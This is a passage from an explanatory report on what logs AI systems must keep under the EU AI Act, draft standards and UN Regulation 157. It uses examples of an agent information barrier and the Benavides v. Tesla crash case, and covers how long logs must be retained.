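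An explanation that the bank requests after the complaint is weaker still. If an employee asks the assistant in September why it recommended the loan in March, the reply comes from whatever model and prompt are running in September. That model can process the transcript but has no access to the calculation that produced the advice. Its answer may be a sensible interpretation of the conversation, as another employee's might be. The bank should log it with the September date and model version so that nobody later mistakes it for a record made in March.

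## What the law requires to be logged: the EU AI Act and automated driving

The bank in the mortgage example could decide how much to log. The EU's AI Act leaves less choice for systems it classes as high-risk. Some are high-risk because they have a use listed in Annex III to the Act, such as screening job applicants, assessing a person's creditworthiness or identifying faces in a crowd. Others are part of products, such as medical devices, that are already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

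Many disputes about agents involve systems that neither annex covers. The Act would probably not require any log from an agent that emails summaries for Alvarez. BankGPT only answers customers' questions, but the logging duties would apply if the bank used it to assess whether applicants could repay a loan.

### General aims for most systems, named fields for one

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page then describes the events by their purpose. The log must cover those relevant to:

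- identifying risks, or substantial modifications to the system;
- the provider's monitoring of the system after it goes on the market (the provider is the company that develops it, or sells it under its own name);
- monitoring by the deployer, which is the organisation that uses it.

For most systems, the article specifies nothing more. The provider of a recruitment tool, for example, has to work out whether the log should name the person who rejected an applicant or include the score that person saw.

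Article 12 specifies what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a watchlist. Under Article 12(3), these systems must log at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The last field is the only one in Article 12 that identifies a person who checked the system's output. It supports Article 14(5), which bars the deployer from acting on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it.

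An investigator could use this log to find out who had confirmed a match. But the required fields do not include what the two people saw, how long they looked or whether the second knew the first one's answer, so a log that met only the minimum could not show that they had verified the match "separately". The system also does not have to log the input when it finds no match. This limits the number of bystanders' faces it must record, but nobody could use a log without those inputs to recheck a search that wrongly found nothing.

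The two-person rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law, so there may be no verifiers to record in the log. The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out a different safeguard for police who use such a system after the event to search for a suspect. They must request authorisation within 48 hours from a court or an administrative authority whose decisions courts can review. They do not need authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence, but they must document every use in the police file. A court's own record of its authorisation would be independent of the police.

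### The power to intervene and the use of it

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, these people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

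These provisions mostly concern what a person is able to do. Outside biometric identification, neither article specifies a record of what the person did in a particular case. Suppose an insurer's doctors signed refusals in batches of fifty, as former Cigna doctors described. The insurer could show that the doctors were qualified, had authority to reverse any refusal and had a working override button. An investigator would still not know whether a doctor had considered a particular patient.

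*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies tend to offer an organisational chart as proof of oversight. It recommends recording a named reviewer, their authority to decide, what should trigger an intervention, who they escalate problems to, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. The first four describe a plan, so the record of what happened is the most useful in a dispute.

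### Later dates and older systems

These duties do not yet apply. The original Act set start dates of 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2027 for AI in products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It cites delays in technical standards and in setting up the national authorities that will enforce the rules. It did not change the wording of Articles 12, 14, 19 or 26.

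Under the regulation, the rules apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date. If one unit was sold before that date, later units of the same model are exempt too. A provider could therefore launch a recruitment tool in November 2027 and keep selling identical copies without the required logs. AI software usually changes often, so the exemption may not last long, although providers and regulators may disagree about which changes are significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

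The Commission may also reduce the logging duties for some products. It must specify by August 2027 where other EU safety laws already offer equivalent protection, and it can then limit the requirements of several articles, including 12, 14 and 19.

### What the draft standards add

Because Article 12 is so general, much of the detail will come from technical standards. A provider that follows a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. Two draft standards deal with logging, the international ISO/IEC 24970 and the European prEN 18229-1. According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), the international draft supplies the technical foundation and the European one connects it to the Act.

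Neither standard was finished in early June 2026. Smith reported then that the international one had just become a final draft, and ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* lists the same status. National standards bodies have been able to comment on the European draft since 28 May 2026, and *AI trustworthiness framework*, from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), gives 30 May 2027 as the expected publication date. If it is published then, providers of Annex III systems will have about six months to apply it.

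VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, describes an earlier version of the international draft. Routine operation, automated monitoring and human interventions would trigger log entries. These would include error codes, failed operations, recovery attempts, times, component identifiers and, "where privacy permits", user identifiers. The draft offers a sample data structure but does not require a fixed format. Much of this information would help an engineer find a fault, but it would be less useful for the email to press@example.net, where every component worked and the dispute is about permission.

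The European draft has some stronger provisions. Its definition of an event includes an expected change that did not occur, which could cover an approval that never arrived. If a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the provider must also ensure that logs last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it.

The draft's definition of traceability is narrower than an injured person might want. The logs must let a regulator or the provider verify that the system was operating as the version on the market and within its intended purpose. A system could pass that test even if a member of staff used it without permission. The draft also defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness", a much higher standard than a hash chain can meet.

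Several drafts at the IETF address agents more directly, including Emirdag's format for logs that a custodian keeps and Kühlewind and Birkholz's scheme for linking records. These are individual proposals, which anyone can submit and which have no official standing. They expire after six months unless someone renews them. Even AIMS, which a working group has adopted, is unfinished. A firm may find these formats useful, but following one would not create a presumption that the firm complies with the AI Act.

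### When a log can answer a legal question

A provider could record many events and still be unable to answer a court's or regulator's question. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, proposes a test for whether the records can answer it. The test covers yes-or-no questions about particular events, such as whether an agent had authority to make a payment, but not questions about a system's general behaviour, such as whether it is fair.

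A record *E* answers a question *D* if some procedure *f*, applied to *E*, gives the true answer in every case the question covers. No such procedure exists if two of those cases have different true answers but leave the same record, as in Zhao's same-records lemma.

Many legal questions are about whether an event of a particular legal category stood in a particular relation to another event. Janssen argues that a record can be used to answer such a question only if it contains both the category and the relation, explicitly or in an equivalent form. He applies this to four examples.

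| Legal question | What a bare log shows | What the record also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Did protected data leave the organisation? | An agent sent something | The category of the data, and whether the channel led outside |
| Could a person have intervened? | The action took place | Who had authority to stop it, and how long they had |
| Did an information barrier hold? | One agent read a file and another sent a message | Which side of the barrier each was on, and whether the message drew on the file |
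| Was delegated authority valid? | An agent used a permission | What the permission covered, when it was valid and whether anyone had revoked it |

Article 12 does not expressly require logs to contain legal categories or these relations. Janssen therefore thinks a log could satisfy the recording duty and still be inadequate evidence that the human oversight required by Article 14 was possible, though he does not claim that the Act requires any particular format. His reading is reasonable, but a regulator could argue that a log without these relations does not comply with Article 12, because the article requires traceability appropriate to the system's purpose.

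### The information barrier

Banks keep employees who know about an unannounced takeover apart from those who trade shares. Janssen imagines a firm with an agent on each side. Agent A may read the confidential deal room, and agent B may send messages to the trading desk. Suppose the log contains two entries:

- 10:00: Agent A reads *offer.pdf*. Permitted.
- 10:04: Agent B sends a message to the trading desk. Permitted.

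B may have summarised that morning's newspapers, or A may have put a note about the offer in a shared folder and B may have used it in the message. The log contains the same two entries either way, and each action was permitted, so nobody can tell from the log whether information crossed the barrier.

A better record would show that A wrote the note after reading *offer.pdf*, that B read the note at 10:03 and that B's message drew on it. Without these links, an auditor would know that a confidential file had been read and a message sent to traders, but not that one led to the other. The record would also label the file as confidential and the trading desk as barred from receiving it, so that an auditor following the chain would know it crossed a barrier.

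A firm that can make only one of the two additions to its logging should usually start with the links. If nobody recorded that B had opened the note, that link may be impossible to recover. An auditor could still recover the labels later from a dated list of confidential folders, provided the log identifies the file.

Even a recorded link can be ambiguous when the agent is a language model, because B might read the note and then write only about the newspapers. One solution, called taint tracking, is to treat everything an agent writes after reading confidential material as confidential. This requires only one well-labelled record, but it will flag many harmless messages.

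A stricter definition of the barrier, called noninterference, requires that the message would have been the same if the confidential file had said something else. A single run can't show this, so the firm would have to rerun B with a different file and allow for the model's random variation. The bank could test the mortgage conversation in a similar way, by rerunning it without the remark about the customer's brother. Janssen also accepts that a record will miss information that passes through an unlogged tool, or that a person reads on one screen and types into another.

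Janssen describes the criterion as necessary but not sufficient. A log with every label and link can still be false or incomplete. The criterion also follows closely from its definitions, so its practical value depends on how often real logs lack these labels and links and whether experts can manage without them.

Janssen has planned an experiment on the second point but has reported no results. Three panels of experts would judge the same cases. The first would see a plain action log, the second would also see how items derived from one another, and the third would see both those links and the legal categories. If the first panel did as well as the third on questions about relations, Janssen would accept that the criterion was false or trivial in that setting. Comparing the second and third panels may be more informative, because experts can often guess a legal category from a file's name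 but rarely a missing link.

### What an automated car must record

The AI Act's duties do not apply directly to cars, which it leaves to vehicle safety law. That law has a much more specific logging rule for automated driving, in UN Regulation No. 157. The regulation has been in force since 2021, is part of the EU's approval rules for vehicles, and covers automated lane keeping systems. These systems drive the car on motorways and similar roads, and the driver may stop watching the road until the system prompts them to take over.

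The car must have a data storage system for automated driving, which records each of the following.

| Event | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The driver switches the system on or off | When the system was driving |
| The driver overrides it by steering, braking or accelerating | When and how the driver intervened |
| The system asks the driver to take over, and why | Whether the driver had a warning, and how much time |
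| The system begins or ends an emergency manoeuvre | Whether it reacted to an immediate danger |
| The system begins to bring the car to a safe stop | Whether it had given up waiting for the driver |
| The car detects a collision or a serious failure | How the other events relate to the accident |

Each entry has a date and a time accurate to within a second, and investigators must be able to identify the software version. The data must survive a severe crash, be adequately protected against tampering and be readable through a standard connection. The regulation leaves rules on who may access the data to national and regional law.

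This record meets Janssen's test for the question of who was in control. The entries already use the legally relevant categories, such as an override or a request to take over, and the recorded times show how these events relate. An investigator can therefore check, at least roughly, whether a person could have intervened.

Suppose the recorder shows a request to take over at 14:02:10 and a collision at 14:02:16, with no override in between, so the system was still driving. Under the regulation, the car must give the driver at least ten seconds to respond before it starts its safe stop, unless there is a severe failure. Not taking over within six seconds would therefore be weak evidence that the driver was careless. The entries do not show whether the system should have noticed the danger sooner, or whether another driver swerved into the lane.

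Now suppose the driver grabbed the wheel at 14:02:15. According to the record, the driver was in control when the cars collided, but the system may have created the danger and left the driver one second to escape it. A court would need to know what the sensors detected, how the system was meant to react and what a reasonable driver could have done. The one-second tolerance may also matter if investigators have to match the recorder's timestamps to those of a roadside camera with its own clock.

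The manufacturer designs the recorder, so its record is not fully independent when the manufacturer is a party to the dispute. An approval authority examines the design before the car goes on sale, but it does not check the entries from a particular crash. An override is still easier to interpret than Alvarez's click because someone physically turned the wheel or pressed a pedal, although the driver could have done so by accident.

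### *Benavides v. Tesla*: when the manufacturer has the data

A crash in Florida in April 2019 shows how much can depend on records that only the manufacturer can easily obtain. According to the legal reference site Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on a two-lane road when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at 65 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, pushing it into Naibel Benavides Leon, who died, and Dillon Angulo, who was severely injured. Tesla's Autopilot had detected the stop sign, the parked car and one of the pedestrians.

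Regulation 157 did not apply, because the United States does not use the UN vehicle rules and Autopilot was a driver-assistance system that required McGee to keep watching the road. The evidence therefore depended on the data Tesla had chosen to collect.

The *Washington Post* reported in August 2025 that the car had sent a record of the crash to Tesla's servers within minutes. Tesla told the plaintiffs for years that it did not have this record. The plaintiffs hired a specialist who recovered data from the car's computer and found evidence of the upload. Tesla then found the record on its servers. It said it had made a mistake and denied hiding anything.

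The plaintiffs probably could not have disproved Tesla's answer without the surviving computer. If the car had also sent a hash of the upload to an independent party, they would have had proof that a record existed, but not its contents. Regulation 157's standard connection would also have reduced their dependence on Tesla by letting someone with lawful access read the basic events from the car. It would not have given them video or a full account of what Autopilot had detected.

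The case also shows why a record of who was in control cannot settle who was at fault. Tesla argued that McGee was solely to blame because his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot defectively and failed to warn drivers adequately about its limits. The jury assigned about two-thirds of the fault to McGee and one-third to Tesla. Jurors could accept that McGee had overridden the system and still conclude that Tesla's design had contributed to the crash.

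The verdict against Tesla was $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. The Washington Legal Foundation, an advocacy group, argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that Tesla's conduct did not deserve punishment and that the jury had found the driver primarily responsible. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) describes a business coalition's request that the court set aside the whole verdict, partly on the grounds that it would oblige carmakers to adopt features that are not standard. The Chamber still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026. A reversal on either ground would not change what the recovered data showed.

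### How long to keep the logs

Article 19 of the AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same duty for deployers. Each party has to keep only the logs under its control. If a recruitment tool runs on the provider's servers, an employer that uses it may have no logs to keep, and a rejected applicant may have to seek evidence from a company they have never dealt with. Financial institutions must keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

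Logs kept for only the six-month minimum may be gone before a dispute begins. The *Benavides* plaintiffs sued in 2021, about two years after the crash, and many subpostmasters challenged Horizon's figures much later than that. Microsoft's default of 180 days for audit entries falls just short of the minimum, since six calendar months last at least 181 days. A deployer relying on a log with that default for a high-risk system would have to change the setting.

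Keeping everything for longer creates privacy risks. A biometric log contains people's faces, and a recruitment log may reveal an applicant's health or family circumstances. EU data protection law generally requires organisations to delete personal data when they no longer need them, and the amended AI Act expressly leaves that law in force. The six-month minimum also does not apply where EU or national law, "in particular" data protection law, provides otherwise, so a firm cannot use the logging duty to justify an unlimited archive.

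Under the rules on police searches, if a court refuses to authorise a search that the police have already started, they must stop it and delete the personal data linked to it. Deleting the data protects the person they were looking for, but it could also destroy evidence of an unlawful search. The duty to document every use in the police file should preserve some of that evidence. A sensible entry would record the officer's name, the time, the stated reason and the court's refusal, but not the images.

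Other organisations could separate their records similarly. They need proof of who authorised an action for as long as someone may bring a claim, but they can often delete the content sooner. A complaint should suspend deletion of everything relevant to it. Germany's Road Traffic Act similarly requires deletion of the records of who was in control of an automated car after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident.

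Suspending deletion helps only people who complain before the logs are deleted. Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them. Articles 12, 19 and 26 do not give those people a right to see the logs, although data protection law lets them request a copy of their personal data. If deployers also included the logs' deletion date in the notice, a rejected applicant would know how long they had to ask.
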